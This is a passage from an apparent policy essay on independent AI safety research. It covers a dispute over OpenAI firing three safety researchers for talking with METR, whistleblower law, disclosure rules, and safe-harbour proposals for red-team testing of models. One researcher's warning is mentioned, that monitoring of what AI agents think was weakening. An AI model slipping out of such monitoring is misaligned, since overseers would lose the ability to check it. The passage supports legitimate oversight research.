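The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. The three also wrote a letter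 to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Disappearing messages could indicate a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The researchers had openly criticised the company for weeks before the dismissals, which is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI could have had a valid complaint about one conversation and also been glad to lose three critics.

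SB 53 might protect a researcher who was fired for warning managers about a catastrophic danger, but it would not obviously protect him for telling METR, because outside evaluators are not on the law's list of people to whom protected disclosures can be made. This distinction makes sense for a leak of trade secrets, but it works badly when the company has invited the evaluator in and the employee's job is to answer its questions.

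Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. If staff believe this, they will give evaluators shorter answers and fewer unprompted warnings, whatever OpenAI's actual reason for the dismissals was. Apollo's researchers, who began their work at OpenAI after the dismissals, may be especially affected because they can speak only to authorised employees.

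A written list of what employees may discuss would protect both them and their employer. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee can follow a rule like that, and a company that dismisses someone for breaking it can say which part they broke.

### Testing without a negotiated contract

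Researchers can avoid most of these restrictions by testing a released model as ordinary users, which requires no confidentiality agreement or approval to publish. But they must accept the developer's terms of service, which often forbid the behaviour that safety researchers want to test.

In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues to protect researchers who look for weaknesses in AI models. They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited such research. A developer could close a researcher's account, sometimes without explanation or a way to appeal. It might also sue, for example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prosecutors and companies have used against security researchers.

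They asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour like the one later proposed for embedded work, but open to anyone doing good-faith research in the public interest. The second was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension or restriction. Many researchers use the same accounts for other work, so losing access could hurt them more than the threat of a lawsuit that is never filed. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

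Some companies already protected traditional security research, such as breaking into someone else's account, but not research into whether a model gives dangerous advice. OpenAI extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after it saw an early draft of the proposal. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to anyone about to publish an embarrassing result.

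Companies reasonably worry that attackers will claim to be researchers, because requests for help with a hundred cyberattacks look much the same in the logs whatever their purpose. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could review applications for access, or suspensions that researchers consider unfair. To receive legal protection, a researcher would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, so someone who sold the successful attacks would not qualify.

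The duty to follow a disclosure procedure effectively requires researchers to tell the developer first. Unless the procedure sets a fixed date after which they may publish, researchers without a contract are in much the same position as those who signed one.

A safe harbour also can't replace negotiated access. Outsiders who test a released model can't see its earlier versions, the developer's monitoring or the models the developer uses only internally. They would probably have found the cyberattack weakness in the running example eventually, but only after the release that the evaluator was trying to delay.
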